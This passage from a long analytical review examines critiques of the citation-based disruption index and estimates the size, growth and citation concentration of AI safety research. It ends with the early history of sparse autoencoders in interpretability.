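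Petersen and colleagues found the opposite after adjusting for references and citations, but the effect was small, with papers by 25 authors scoring 0.09 standard deviations higher than papers by two. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team size and its negative impact on the disruption index*, replied that the five-year citation window had caused the reversal. They reproduced the positive effect with that window, but the negative effect returned with windows of ten years or more, even with the same adjustments. They attribute this to small teams' work often taking longer to gain recognition. Most of their comparisons used papers from different years for different windows, which could have affected the result, but they found the same pattern when they applied a short and a long window to the same 676,831 papers from 2005.

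Leibel and Bornmann tested how much the answer depends on such choices. They ran 320 versions of the analysis on 108,322 papers from 2000 to 2005, using only papers whose references were all in the Web of Science. The versions differed in the definition of the index, the citation window, the adjustments and the treatment of extreme cases. Small teams were significantly more disruptive in 222 versions and significantly less disruptive in 38. The 60 versions they considered most defensible all compared papers by the same author and used citation windows of at least ten years. Small teams were significantly more disruptive in 58 of these, and the other two showed no clear effect.

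The average effect in the 60 versions was 0.0091 standard deviations per additional author, so a team of seven would score about 0.05 standard deviations lower than a team of two. For comparison, the gap between the median author and one at the 90th percentile was 0.3. Adjusting for the number of references changed the original 320 estimates by 0.0013 on average, while comparing authors with themselves changed them by 0.0075. Controlling for list length therefore mattered little in this sample, though it covered only six years and excluded papers with fewer than ten references.

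In October 2026, Huang and Xie argued that large teams are more disruptive. In their data, larger teams generally cite more, so they randomly deleted references from those teams' papers until the distribution of list lengths matched that of solo authors. The average disruption index fell with team size before the deletions and rose with it afterward, whether they counted citations for two years, for 30 or without limit.

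This reversal is weaker evidence than it looks. Authors who list only 10 references probably choose the most relevant ones, but cutting a list from 30 to 10 at random has a two in three chance of deleting the most important reference. Later papers that cite both the work and that reference may then move from Nⱼ to Nᵢ, making the work seem more disruptive than if its authors had chosen a short list themselves. Only larger teams' papers lose references, so the method may overcorrect in their favor. Huang and Xie describe the method as a diagnostic test, not as evidence of cause and effect.

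Their explanation also fits the 2010s better than the 1980s. In the 2010s, papers with ten or more authors had 43 references on average, compared with 36 for solo papers. In the 1980s, papers with ten or more authors had 22, compared with 25 for solo papers. The main deletion test used papers published before 1990. List length could still explain the small-team advantage in that period if solo authors wrote more papers with very short lists, even though their average was higher.

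Huang and Xie's other method was a new measure, the one-reference disruption index. For each of a paper's references, it counts the later papers that cite only the paper, only the reference, or both, and applies the usual formula. The paper's score is the average over its references, so adding a reference no longer enlarges a single combined Nₖ. The average score rose from 0.19 for solo papers to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. It increased with team size in all four broad areas of science and in every decade from the 1950s to the 2010s.

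Lin and colleagues replied the same month in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*. They point out that obscure references almost always produce high scores. If N later papers cite the new work, a of them also cite a given reference, and b papers cite only the reference, the score for that reference is

d = (N − 2a)/(N + b).

d is negative only if more than half of the papers citing the new work also cite the reference. If 100 papers cite the new work and only 10 papers have cited the reference, d must be at least 0.8. A long list usually contains many obscure references, and their high d values can outweigh a negative value for the famous paper on which the work was based.

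They illustrate this with a 1995 paper by Davis and others, who produced a Bose–Einstein condensate, an unusual state of matter, from sodium atoms. Anderson and others had recently done the same with rubidium. The Davis paper scores −0.59 when compared with the Anderson paper alone, and 0.96 when compared with an optical-trap paper that has about 150 citations. Its overall score is 0.61 on the one-reference index and −0.55 on the original index. The original score describes the Davis paper much better, because the paper confirmed and extended an earlier discovery.

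Lin and colleagues found in 9.4 million journal articles that, among papers with the same number of authors, those with longer reference lists had higher one-reference scores. Huang and Xie acknowledge such a relationship and claim only to have removed the automatic penalty for longer lists. The new index may therefore have replaced a bias against long lists with a bias in their favor. The formula also suggests a bias toward highly cited work. With a = 2 and b = 8, d is 0.33 for a paper with 10 citations and 0.89 for one with 100. Wu, Wang and Evans found that larger teams' papers receive more citations on average, so this second bias could also explain part of the rise from 0.19 to 0.25.

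Lin and colleagues then compared papers with exactly 20, 30 or 40 references. Teams, especially those of ten or more, were more likely than solo authors to write papers that scored in the lowest 5 percent on the original index. This is a fairer way to hold list length constant than deleting references, but it covers only strongly consolidating papers. Large teams could also be overrepresented among highly disruptive papers. In addition, the articles date from 1900 to 2015, and a list of 30 references was much rarer in 1930 than in 2010. Comparing papers from the same field and year, across the whole range of scores, would be more informative.

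The two sides could also test the main objection to the new index, noted by Zhou and colleagues, that it gives every reference equal weight. Huang and Xie define a second version that gives more weight to highly cited references, but their reported results use equal weights. If the advantage of large teams disappeared in the weighted version, obscure references would be the likely cause of the reversal.

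## Checks of the index against prizes, text and products

Huang and Xie and their critics need outside evidence about which papers were disruptive, because the formulas alone can't show which index ranks papers correctly. Researchers have looked for this evidence in prizes, expert opinion and scientists' views of their own work, with conflicting results. Others have asked whether innovation also looks less disruptive on measures that don't use citations.

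### Prize-winning papers

In November 2026, Zhou and colleagues tested eight disruption indices on 10.7 million papers published from 1990 to 2020. They assumed that honored papers are more disruptive than others. They used five sets of honored papers: 35 associated with the Turing Award in computer science, 196 with the Lasker Awards in medicine, 63 with Nobel Prizes, 51 milestones from the *Physical Review* journals, and 247 from *Science* magazine's breakthroughs of the year. For each index, they calculated the probability that a randomly chosen honored paper scores higher than a randomly chosen paper from the rest. Random scores would give 0.5. The standard disruption index averaged 0.47 across the five sets, while plain citation counts averaged 0.95.

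Huang and Xie had run a similar test a month earlier, using a different database and papers of any age published before 2020:

| Honored papers | Standard index (Zhou and colleagues) | Standard index (Huang and Xie) | Citation counts (Zhou and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing Award | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Lasker Awards | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| Nobel Prize | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.999 |
| *Physical Review* milestones | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
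| *Science* breakthroughs | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.99 |

Both tests used the same formula, so the differences in their results must come from the choice of papers and the data. Huang and Xie included 468 Nobel papers, most of them probably from before 1990, when reference lists were shorter. The index performed close to chance on one sample of Nobel papers and fairly well on another, which makes it hard to trust for comparisons between periods.

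Zhou and colleagues set two main criteria: an index should beat chance, and adding it to citation counts should identify honored papers at least 1 percent better than citation counts alone. No index met both. Three, including the one-reference index, beat chance for all five sets but added almost nothing to citation counts. The other five, including the standard index, reached that 1 percent improvement only for the Turing Award. That set has just 35 papers, and the researchers could adjust the index's weight, so the improvement may be luck.

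The comparison with citation counts is also too strict. Citation counts alone reach 0.9986 for the Nobel papers, and a score 1 percent higher would exceed the maximum of 1, so no index could have passed. Prize-winning papers are famous, and almost any measure of fame will pick them out of ten million mostly obscure papers. Leibel and Bornmann add that experts may look at citation counts when deciding which papers to honor.

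Prizes also reward important work whether or not it displaces anything. Zhou and colleagues compare their test to expecting a school fitness score to identify future world champions. *Is groundbreaking research disruptive?*, by Leibel, Tekles and colleagues, cites an analysis of 335 papers from the *Science* breakthroughs, which found that 77 percent addressed a known question in line with existing theory and only 11 percent challenged the earlier literature. A good measure of displacement should give most of these papers low scores, so the result of 0.25 may be correct.

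An average near 0.5 can also hide a real pattern. Suppose half of the honored papers score 0.3, the other half score −0.3, and every other paper scores zero. The probability is exactly 0.5, even though the index separates honored papers from the rest perfectly. The prize tests therefore show that a high score is a poor guide to which papers are most important, but they do not show that the scores are random noise.

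Comparing honored papers with equally cited ones removes the advantage of fame. Leibel and Bornmann describe a study by Wang and others that matched 268 papers by Nobel and Lasker winners with biomedical papers from the same year that had the same number of authors and almost the same number of citations. The standard index did not reliably distinguish the two groups.

Studies that did not match papers on citations disagree. In one, 877 Nobel papers averaged 0.10 on the index, which put them in the top 2 percent of all papers. In another, 557 Nobel papers averaged 0.236, while ordinary papers from the same journals averaged 0.239. Leibel and Bornmann conclude that such results depend heavily on the discipline, the age of the papers and the citation window.

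### Judgments by experts and authors

Defenders of the index rely more on a 2019 survey by Wu, Wang and Evans. They asked scholars in fields from mathematics to psychology to name papers that disrupted their field and papers that extended or improved earlier work. Twenty scholars gave 190 responses. According to *Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas*, the index matched every choice of the most disruptive paper and all but six choices of the most consolidating one. The papers named as disruptive had an average index score of 0.21, and the others averaged −0.011. The index reached 0.83 on the probability scale that Zhou and colleagues used.

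This is a fairer test than the prizes, because the scholars were answering a question about disruption instead of importance and both groups contained notable papers, but it is small. The researchers had also shown the scholars an example of each kind of paper, and people asked for examples tend to pick clear ones. One choice was Watson and Crick's paper on DNA, which scores 0.62 after five years and 0.96 when all later citations are counted. An index could identify such extreme cases and still be unable to rank ordinary papers, which make up nearly all of the yearly averages in studies of decline.

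*The Disruption Index Measures Displacement* offers larger-scale evidence from 49,077 papers with more than 100 citations and scores above 0.2. These papers share a field with their most-cited reference 52 percent of the time, compared with 1.4 percent if the pairing were random. The paper takes this as a sign that disruptive work gives new answers to old questions. But scientists mostly cite work in their own field, so a more useful comparison would be with consolidating papers, which may share a field with their most-cited references just as often.

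Tests with larger groups of experts give the index partial support. Bornmann and Tekles (2020), in *Convergent validity of several indicators measuring disruptiveness with milestone assignments*, used milestone papers chosen by the editors of *Physical Review Letters*. The 39 milestones in their sample scored 0.15 higher on the index than similar papers from the same journal. A variant of the index did better, with a gap of 0.24. This variant counts a later paper as consolidating only if it cites at least five of the original work's references, so a single famous reference has less effect.

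In *Do disruption index indicators measure what they propose to measure?*, Bornmann, Devarakonda and colleagues (2019) compared index scores with the tags that expert reviewers attach to biomedical papers, such as "technical advance" and "confirmation." Leibel and Bornmann's review gives the results for eight tags that the researchers expected to go with high or low scores. The standard index moved in the predicted direction for five, not much better than the four expected by chance. Papers tagged "new finding" tended to score lower, and papers that reviewers considered good for teaching scored higher. The researchers also predicted low scores for refutations, which is doubtful because a refutation might well displace the claim it refutes.

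Scientists' opinions of their own work do not match the index. Leibel and colleagues used survey answers about 1,214 papers by 459 scientists in Norway, who considered 27 percent of the papers groundbreaking. Among papers by the same author, those rated groundbreaking scored slightly lower than the rest. The survey did not define "groundbreaking," and the scientists mostly used it for work that was both original and important, so this is another test of something close to disruption but not identical to it. More worrying, half of the scores lay between −0.005 and 0, so the index can barely distinguish one ordinary paper from another.

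### What else could produce a high score

Larrègue and Gingras object to the index itself, regardless of the quality of the data. A later author who cites a paper but not its references may consider the earlier work obsolete, but may also lack space, not know about it, or prefer a convenient summary. The formula counts all of these as disruption. Jager and Kellner (2026) also doubt that the index measures either disruption or progress, particularly in the social sciences.

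Larrègue and Gingras criticize the 2026 article by Cui and colleagues that also examined mandatory retirement. Its main finding was that, among 64,385 scientists with careers of at least 40 years, the chance of writing a paper among the most disruptive 10 percent fell sharply with career age in every field. The article also reported that countries with younger scientists tend to produce more disruptive work.

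One of the critics' examples is a paper that only three later papers cite. If two of them cite it alone and the third also cites one of its references, its score is

(2 − 1)/3 = 0.33.

Nobody would call such an obscure paper a breakthrough. The example is somewhat artificial, because it assumes that no other later paper cites any of the paper's references. If 100 did, the score would fall to 1/103, or about 0.01. But in the comparison of countries, every paper with a score above zero counted as disruptive, so this one would qualify either way.

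When Larrègue and Gingras redrew that comparison with all the countries labeled, Iraq and Nigeria ranked as the most disruptive, with 57.5 and 56 percent of their papers scoring above zero on the index. India was 26th with 34.3 percent, and China was 66th with 26.9 percent. Career length cannot explain the gap, since scientists in Iraq, Nigeria and China had all been publishing for an average of 5.2 to 5.5 years. The ten highest-ranking countries had an average of about 2,600 authors each, compared with about 40,000 for the ten lowest.

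Larrègue and Gingras suggest that scientists in small research systems may replace international references with local ones. Database coverage is another likely cause, because Cui and colleagues used OpenAlex, which omits references to works outside the database. Papers that cite local journals may therefore appear to cite fewer earlier works than they do.

The ranking of countries is strong evidence against using the index to compare groups with different citation habits and coverage. Papers from 1950 and 2010 differ in both ways, so the objection also applies to the historical decline. The ranking does not prove that the index fails when researchers compare similar papers from one field, country and year.

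The result for career age has a related weakness. A scientist who started in 1960 wrote late-career papers around 2000, when reference lists were longer and the index was lower for everyone. Unless Cui and colleagues ranked each paper only against others from the same year, some of the apparent effect of aging could come from this general decline.

### Decline without citations

If innovation has become less disruptive, measures that don't rely on citations should show it too. The most convenient source of such measures is the inventory by Wu and colleagues, who collected 1,587 works citing any of four well-known papers on the disruption index, added some by hand, and kept 105 studies with evidence on trends. A few of these use text, economic data or product features. Wu and colleagues argue that such studies are unlikely to share the weaknesses of citation data.

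The longest text-based series covers US patents from 1930 to 2010. According to the inventory, Bowen and others found that the average patent's disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. They link the fall to slower growth in the use of patents' vocabulary. This supports a decline, although growth rates also tend to fall as a literature accumulates. Ten more patents using a term double its use if ten patents already contain it, but raise it by only 1 percent if a thousand do.

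The disruption index may not agree closely with text-based measures of breakthroughs. Yang compared it with one such measure for more than six million patents from 1980 to 2017. The index fell steadily, while the text measure rose and fell with the economy. Missing references to patents from before 1976 could explain part of this difference, since they inflate early index scores but don't affect a patent's wording.

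Text can also show whether a field's central ideas are changing, which is closer to the question of a lasting canon. Kedrick and others examined 2.6 million papers in physics and the social sciences from 1965 to 2016 and found that turnover in core concepts declined by about 16 percent. The average disruption index fell much more, by 90 percent or more. Russell Funk, who helped create the index, is a coauthor of the study.

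Economic data show nearly the opposite timing from the original patent scores. Bessen and others measured how often rivals displace the leading firms in American industries. This rate rose from 1970 until the late 1990s, then fell to less than half of its peak. The patent scores fell during the 1980s and 1990s and leveled off after about 2000. If both series measured the same loss of disruptive innovation, they should have moved together.

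Whether a firm is displaced also depends on many things besides new ideas. In another study in the inventory, Peters and Walsh attribute part of the decline in new firms to slower population growth. A leading company can survive a disruptive invention by buying the firm that made it. These studies are good evidence that American markets have become less dynamic since 2000, but they provide little evidence about whether new papers displace old ones.

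The product studies apply the disruption formula to networks of similar products instead of citations. He and Lee report that disruption scores fell clearly among 4,114 car models from 2014 to 2023. Jeong and Lee report that the earliest phones from each of four companies scored highest, in data on 12,554 mobile products from 1994 to 2023. The first products in both datasets have few or no recorded predecessors. A car from 2014 may look original only because the records leave out a similar model from 2013. This is probably the same error that missing older references caused in the patent data, and it can affect any network whose records begin at a particular date.

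Moving the starting date of the data, as Macher and colleagues did for patents, would test whether that date produces the decline. If cars from 2017 scored unusually high once the data began in 2017, most of the decline would be an artifact.

### Exceptions, including AI

Some fields in the inventory, such as fetal surgery and economics papers that use machine learning, have become more disruptive. Wu and colleagues take such exceptions as evidence that the overall decline is real, because they expect a fault in the measure to affect every field. This does not follow, because the length of reference lists and the number of missing records vary between fields, so the resulting errors vary too, as they did in the patent data.

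AI research is the most striking exception. Tang and others ranked 646,100 AI papers from 1950 to 2019 by disruptiveness. The average rank fell continuously until 2014, then rose sharply as deep learning came to dominate the field. The field was growing rapidly during this rise. The rise also fits what most researchers would say about the period, when neural networks replaced many older methods.

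Other studies of AI reached different results. Cao and Cai found a noticeable decline in disruption over the past two decades in almost every category of AI patents. A study that measured disruption from the content of papers found a decline among AI researchers between 1961 and 2023. A master's thesis covering 1980 to 2020 also found that AI papers had been getting less disruptive in the most recent years.

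Papers and patents could really have moved in different directions if researchers were replacing old methods while companies built products on the new ones. But that cannot explain why the studies of papers conflict with each other. Those studies used different databases and measures, so part of the conflict may come from those differences rather than from AI. Researchers could find out how much by computing all the measures for one set of papers.

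### How much the inventory adds

The inventory is a useful guide to the literature, but the number of studies reporting a decline is weak evidence. Wu and colleagues, who include all three of the 2023 study's authors, disclose their search method and include studies in which the trend was a side result, which should reduce the bias toward striking findings. But searching for works that cite papers on the disruption index will mostly find work by researchers who use the index. The group also deliberately left out the much larger literatures on novelty and breakthroughs.

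Most of the studies also use the same formula, and at least 20 use the same database, Microsoft Academic Graph. Seven medical studies, on subjects such as radiology, plastic surgery and pharmacy, may have taken their scores from the 2019 study of team size, since they all cover the same period, 1954 to 2014. If longer reference lists or incomplete records lower the index over time, all of these studies will tend to find a decline. Their agreement shows that the calculation is repeatable, but it doesn't rule out this bias.

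The inventory also records the direction of each trend more clearly than its size. It lists the critique by Holst and colleagues among the studies that found a decline, because a small but statistically significant fall remained in their regressions. It also lists Macher and colleagues there, although they traced most of the fall in patent scores to missing references. Both entries are accurate, but a reader who counts them as support for the 2023 study would misread the critics' conclusions. A table of how far disruptiveness fell after each correction would be more informative than a count of studies by the direction of their trend.

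Falling research productivity does not show that scientists have stopped replacing old ideas or that their attention is stuck on a canon, though it is sometimes cited as further confirmation. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb divided the rate of progress in an area by the number of researchers working on it. They found that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. *Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas* cites this work as evidence that breakthroughs have not kept pace with the growth of science. But chips show how productivity can fall without a decline in displacement, because each generation quickly made the last one obsolete while the next one cost more to produce.

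## The size of AI safety research and the spread of its citations

Chu and Evans's estimates depend on how many papers a field publishes in a year. For AI safety research, that number could be several hundred or more than ten thousand, depending on what counts as safety research.

### Papers and people

The newest narrow count comes from *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a post on the forum LessWrong. It covers ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine learning conferences. A language model read the title and abstract of all 55,794 papers that the conferences had accepted since 2019, and classified 2,328 of them as AI safety:

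| Year | Safety papers | Share of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 8.3% |

Between 2023 and 2025, the number of safety papers grew more than sevenfold, while the conferences' total output nearly doubled. Some of the increase may come from changes in how authors describe their work, because the model was given only titles and abstracts. A paper on protecting models from hostile inputs might mention safety now when it would not have in 2019.

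The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research-data project at Georgetown University, defines AI safety research much more broadly. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, roughly 2 percent of all AI research. Yearly output grew by 312 percent over that period. If the growth rate had been steady, 2023 would have had about 13,600 articles. The true number was probably higher, because ETO reports an especially big jump that year.

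A later release, ETO's *AI safety*, lists 11,829 articles with American authors from 2019 to 2024, or 21 percent of the total. That implies about 56,000 articles in all, or 9,400 a year. These figures are hard to reconcile with the first release, in which American authors had 30 percent of 45,000 articles, or about 13,500. The later count is lower, even though it covers a period that should have had more papers. ETO may have changed its classifier or its records of authors' countries, so its totals are best treated as order-of-magnitude estimates.

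ETO's *How we define AI safety* notes that the field has no authoritative journal and no single category in the main research repositories. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a literature review that also uses a broad definition, found that a significant portion of the papers it reviewed concern safe reinforcement learning, which tries to keep systems from doing damage while they learn by trial and error. Someone who thinks of AI safety as preventing an AI takeover might leave out most of those papers.

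Counts of safety papers differ even between studies of similar conferences. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched 12 conferences for keywords and had a language model check the matches. They found 2,874 papers from 2020 to 2025 that matched only safety keywords, compared with 1,320 in the three-conference count for the same years. The extra conferences explain some of the gap, although their count excludes the 2025 papers from NeurIPS and ICML.

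Counts of people have the same problem. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese (2025) estimated that the equivalent of 600 full-time staff worked on technical AI safety and 500 on policy, governance and advocacy, up from estimates of 300 and 100 for 2022. Technical staff numbers have grown by about 21 percent a year since 2010. McAleese found organizations partly with an AI research tool and estimated staff numbers from their websites. Readers corrected the figures in both directions. A reader at the Center for Human-Compatible AI estimated that it had 18 technical staff, not 10, while a reader at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought that only about a quarter of its 25 listed staff worked on relevant topics.

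A larger uncertainty is whether to include the teams at AI companies that adjust a model's behavior after its initial training. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual survey of the field, puts them at more than 500 people "in some sense". Adding them could nearly double McAleese's technical total.

At the three conferences, safety papers increased more than fifteenfold between 2022 and 2025, while McAleese's staff total nearly tripled. Most of the growth in papers comes from researchers outside the dedicated safety organizations. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a known safety organization or funder. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 papers with available texts did. Chu and Evans's theory implies that these newcomers will cite the field's famous papers to show where their work belongs. But they may not know those papers well and may cite the literature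 of their own specialties instead, in which case rapid growth could weaken the canon, at least at first.

### AI safety on Chu and Evans's scale

Chu and Evans's main results put the year-to-year rank correlation at 0.25 for a field of 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 for one of 100,000. A straight line between those points gives

ρ = 0.25 + 0.245 × log₁₀(N/1,000).

The estimate that controls for time and subject is only 0.09 for each tenfold increase. Applying both to the narrow and broad counts gives these results:

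| Definition of the field | Papers per year | Implied rank correlation | After tenfold growth (0.09) | After tenfold growth (0.245) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three conferences, 2025 | 744 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| ETO, 2019–2024 average | 9,400 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.73 |

The values for the two definitions of AI safety differ by 0.27, a larger amount than tenfold growth would add by either estimate. Whether the field is already large enough for its canon to settle therefore depends mostly on how one defines it.

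Safety papers at the three conferences doubled between 2024 and 2025, and at that rate they would increase tenfold in a little over three years. They would then fill about 60 percent of the conferences' 2025 places, so this pace probably cannot last. At the growth rate in ETO's first release, about 33 percent a year, a tenfold increase would take eight years. In Chu and Evans's controlled regression, the passage of eight years would add another 0.05 to the rank correlation.

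These figures illustrate the size of the effect and are not a forecast. The table's starting points come from the uncontrolled results, because the controlled regression gives each subject its own starting level and nobody has estimated one for AI safety. The line also fails for very small fields: for the nine conference papers of 2019 it gives −0.25, which would mean the most-cited list tended to reverse its order every year. Noise in the counts may account for much of the effect in larger fields.

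AI safety is also a subfield, whereas Chu and Evans studied whole subjects. Safety researchers have to keep up with machine learning in general, and if their overload comes from everything they need to read, the number of safety papers is the wrong measure of it. The three conferences accepted 12,249 papers of all kinds in 2025, which would imply a rank correlation of 0.52. Growth in safety papers would then matter only as far as it increased that total.

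Most AI safety papers, however, are only a few years old, and citation rates can still change quickly at that age. The field's list of most-cited papers may therefore change more than that of an older field of the same size.

Finally, citation databases miss much of the field's work, which appears as forum posts and laboratory reports. For example, the *Shallow review* lists 22 outputs from a single year on AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to subvert the safeguards. The three conferences accepted only nine papers on the topic between 2019 and 2026.

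Databases can also include a work but miss citations to it. Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish many of their papers on their own website, Transformer Circuits. In the comments on *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, a former member of that team wrote that the arXiv copies of two of these papers have almost no citations. Other researchers presumably cite the web versions instead.

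### How concentrated attention is

ETO's data allow a rough calculation of concentration. Alongside its figures for all safety articles, ETO lists what appear to be its top-cited ones, the 10 percent from each year with the most citations. These include 1,643 articles with American authors, averaging 235.3 citations. All 11,829 American articles averaged 48.1, so the top group's share of citations is

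(1,643 × 235.3) / (11,829 × 48.1) ≈ 0.68.

About 14 percent of the American articles received 68 percent of the citations. The Chinese figures are similar, with 14 percent of articles receiving 65 percent. ETO selects the top group separately for each year, so the extra time older articles have had to collect citations cannot explain the result.

Kozlowski and colleagues found that the top 10 percent of papers across science received 44 percent of citations within two years. Citations in safety research look more concentrated, but ETO's group is a larger fraction of the articles and its citation window is longer. ETO's broad definition also combines specialties that may have very different citation rates, which would make citations more unequal overall even if they were fairly even within each specialty.

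Citations are also spread unequally in research on bias in AI, a neighboring field. *Whose fairness?* (Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) collected 692 papers with a median of 9 citations and a mean of 93.5. The less-cited half therefore received less than 5 percent of all the citations. Age probably explains part of this inequality, because the collection includes papers from both 2015 and 2026.

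There is less evidence on whether AI safety and AI ethics, which concentrates on present harms such as discrimination, cite separate literatures. Roytburg and Miller measured co-authorship, though *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) cites their work as a study of citation patterns. They found that 83.1 percent of collaborations were between authors in the same community. The separation looks milder by another of their measures, in which 16.9 percent of safety and ethics researchers could reach one another within five steps through shared co-authors, compared with 21.5 percent when the labels were random. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that people who never write together may still read and cite each other's work.

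Citation maps group related papers but don't measure how evenly citations are spread among them. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), used such a map to locate work on robustness, interpretability and reward learning. The same method could help define the field without relying on keywords.

AI safety researchers spread their effort across many agendas, and no single one dominates. Apart from its lists for individual companies, the *Shallow review* has about 770 entries in more than 70 categories, with some works in several. The five largest categories hold about a quarter of the entries. The largest, with 57, covers red-teaming, which means attacking models to find their faults. Sparse coding, a method of breaking a model's internal activity into simpler features, has 44. Interpretability as a whole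 accounts for 26 percent of the entries and a similar share, 28 percent, of the safety papers at the three conferences, although the two counts used very different methods.

The details in *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* are less reliable. A reader from the company AE Studio reported that a language model had apparently invented the titles of three of its listed outputs, although the links were correct. The review's estimates of staff numbers are often too wide to rank the agendas. For example, its website gives a range of 2 to 20 people for weak-to-strong generalization, which uses weaker models to supervise stronger ones.

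The mix of topics has changed as the field has grown. Adversarial robustness, the study of resistance to hostile inputs, was the largest area at the three conferences from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. This is evidence against the idea that growth has kept the field focused on the same topics. But the same few papers could still receive the most citations within each topic, or across all of them.

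Introductory courses may create a canon independently of citations. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* says the organization has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022, about nine times McAleese's estimate of the number of people working in the field. Other groups reuse its material. *Fellowship Readings*, from the Toronto group TAISI, is almost a copy of BlueDot's alignment curriculum. If thousands of newcomers start with the same readings, those works will be widely known whether or not databases record citations to them.

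Courses can also replace a work much faster than citations can, because an editor only has to change one list. *AGI safety fundamentals curriculum and application* describes an early course that spent about half its time on the arguments for working on safety. The Toronto program instead spends whole weeks on particular techniques, such as learning from human feedback and interpretability. Comparing the reading lists from every version of one course would be an easy way to measure how long works stay in this teaching canon.

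### A study of turnover in AI safety

No published study appears to have measured turnover among the most-cited works in AI safety. The closest attempt to define a canon is *What holds AI safety together?*, in which social science students chose 200 papers from 2015 to 2025 by hand and checked them against four expert reading lists. They used the papers to study co-authorship. They had also considered analyzing citations, but found no convincing way to weight them by time in such a fast-moving field and thought the meaning of citations was too ambiguous.

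Comparing one year's citations with the next year's would largely avoid the weighting problem. Assembling the data is harder. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database of nearly 4,000 papers. Its creator started with about 350 papers and added safety papers that cited at least three of them. This is a reasonable way to find relevant work, but it would bias a study of the canon because it leaves out papers that don't cite the well-known works.

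Researchers should instead select papers by their content, under both a narrow and a broad definition of the field. They should include forum posts and laboratory reports, treat links as citations, and combine different versions of the same work. Like Chu and Evans, they should count only citations from within the field. A commenter on *What holds AI safety together?* noted that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential 2016 research agenda, has about 5,000 citing papers on Google Scholar. That is more than twice the number of safety papers in the three-conference count, so many of the citing papers are probably outside the narrow field.

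A list of the 20 most-cited works would be safer for the early years than a list of 50, although a list of 50 would allow a comparison with Chu and Evans's results. The three conferences accepted only 48 safety papers in 2022, and so few papers would leave many works tied on one or two citations. The study should also report how many works stay on the list from one year to the next, as Chu and Evans do in their supplement, because works can change places without leaving the list.

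To correct for noise, researchers could draw two separate random samples of equal size from each year's citing papers. The correlation between two samples from the same year, r_same, shows how much chance alone disturbs the ranking. Dividing the correlation between samples from adjacent years, r_next, by that figure gives an estimate of real persistence:

persistence = r_next / r_same.

Suppose r_next rises from 0.45 to 0.72 as the field grows, while r_same rises from 0.50 to 0.80. Persistence is 0.9 both before and after, so the list looks much steadier only because citation counts are larger. Researchers should also choose which works to compare by their citations in an earlier year, to avoid selecting works for one lucky year.

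The study would also need comparison fields of similar age that grew at different rates. Research on AI bias is a good candidate. In Shrestha and colleagues' collection, yearly output leveled off, with 145 papers in 2023, 154 in 2024 and 156 in 2025, while safety papers at the three conferences increased sevenfold. If persistence rose in AI safety but not in bias research, growth would be a more likely cause than age. A single pair of fields could differ for many other reasons, so the study should include several more machine learning specialties.

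## Whether early AI safety agendas are hardening

No one has measured turnover in AI safety citations, so the best evidence comes from the histories of individual research agendas. An agenda has hardened if researchers stay with it mainly because others do, even after results that would deter a newcomer who was free to choose. The best-documented case is the sparse autoencoder, an interpretability method. Two leading laboratories adopted it quickly and changed their priorities within about three years, while many researchers elsewhere kept working on it.

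Citation databases hold little of this history. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports that a database search for "mechanistic interpretability" found 3 publications from 2022, 9 from 2023 and 23 from 2024.

### The rise of sparse autoencoders

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain what a neural network does by studying its internal parts. The natural place to start is the single neuron, but early researchers found neurons that responded to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons for its concepts packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to separate them again. It takes x, the list of numbers that represents the model's internal activity at one point, and calculates

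f = ReLU(Wx + b), x̂ = Df + c.

Each entry of f is the strength of one "feature", and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. x̂ is an approximate copy of x, rebuilt from the features. In the standard version, training adjusts W, b, D and c to minimize

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ.

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalizes using many features at once. Researchers hope that each feature will then correspond to one concept, but the formula doesn't guarantee it.

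The agenda began outside the largest laboratories. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge described the sparse autoencoder (SAE) method in a 2022 AI Alignment Forum post that *Sparse Transformer* (2026) cites. Anthropic applied the same general technique to a small language model in October 2023. By May 2024 its researchers had found tens of millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, according to Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability*. Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote in a progress update that scaling SAEs to larger models was one of its two main goals. Anthropic's reputation may have drawn other researchers in, but its experiments were also much larger than the early ones, so we can't tell from the sequence of events whether prestige or evidence attracted them.

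Some researchers saw problems early. Bushnaq (2024) pointed out in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that when x̂ replaces x at a single layer of a language model, the model usually predicts text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability team, replied that the conversion to computing power is hard to do well and that nobody knew how to judge an SAE's quality.

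### Negative results and new priorities

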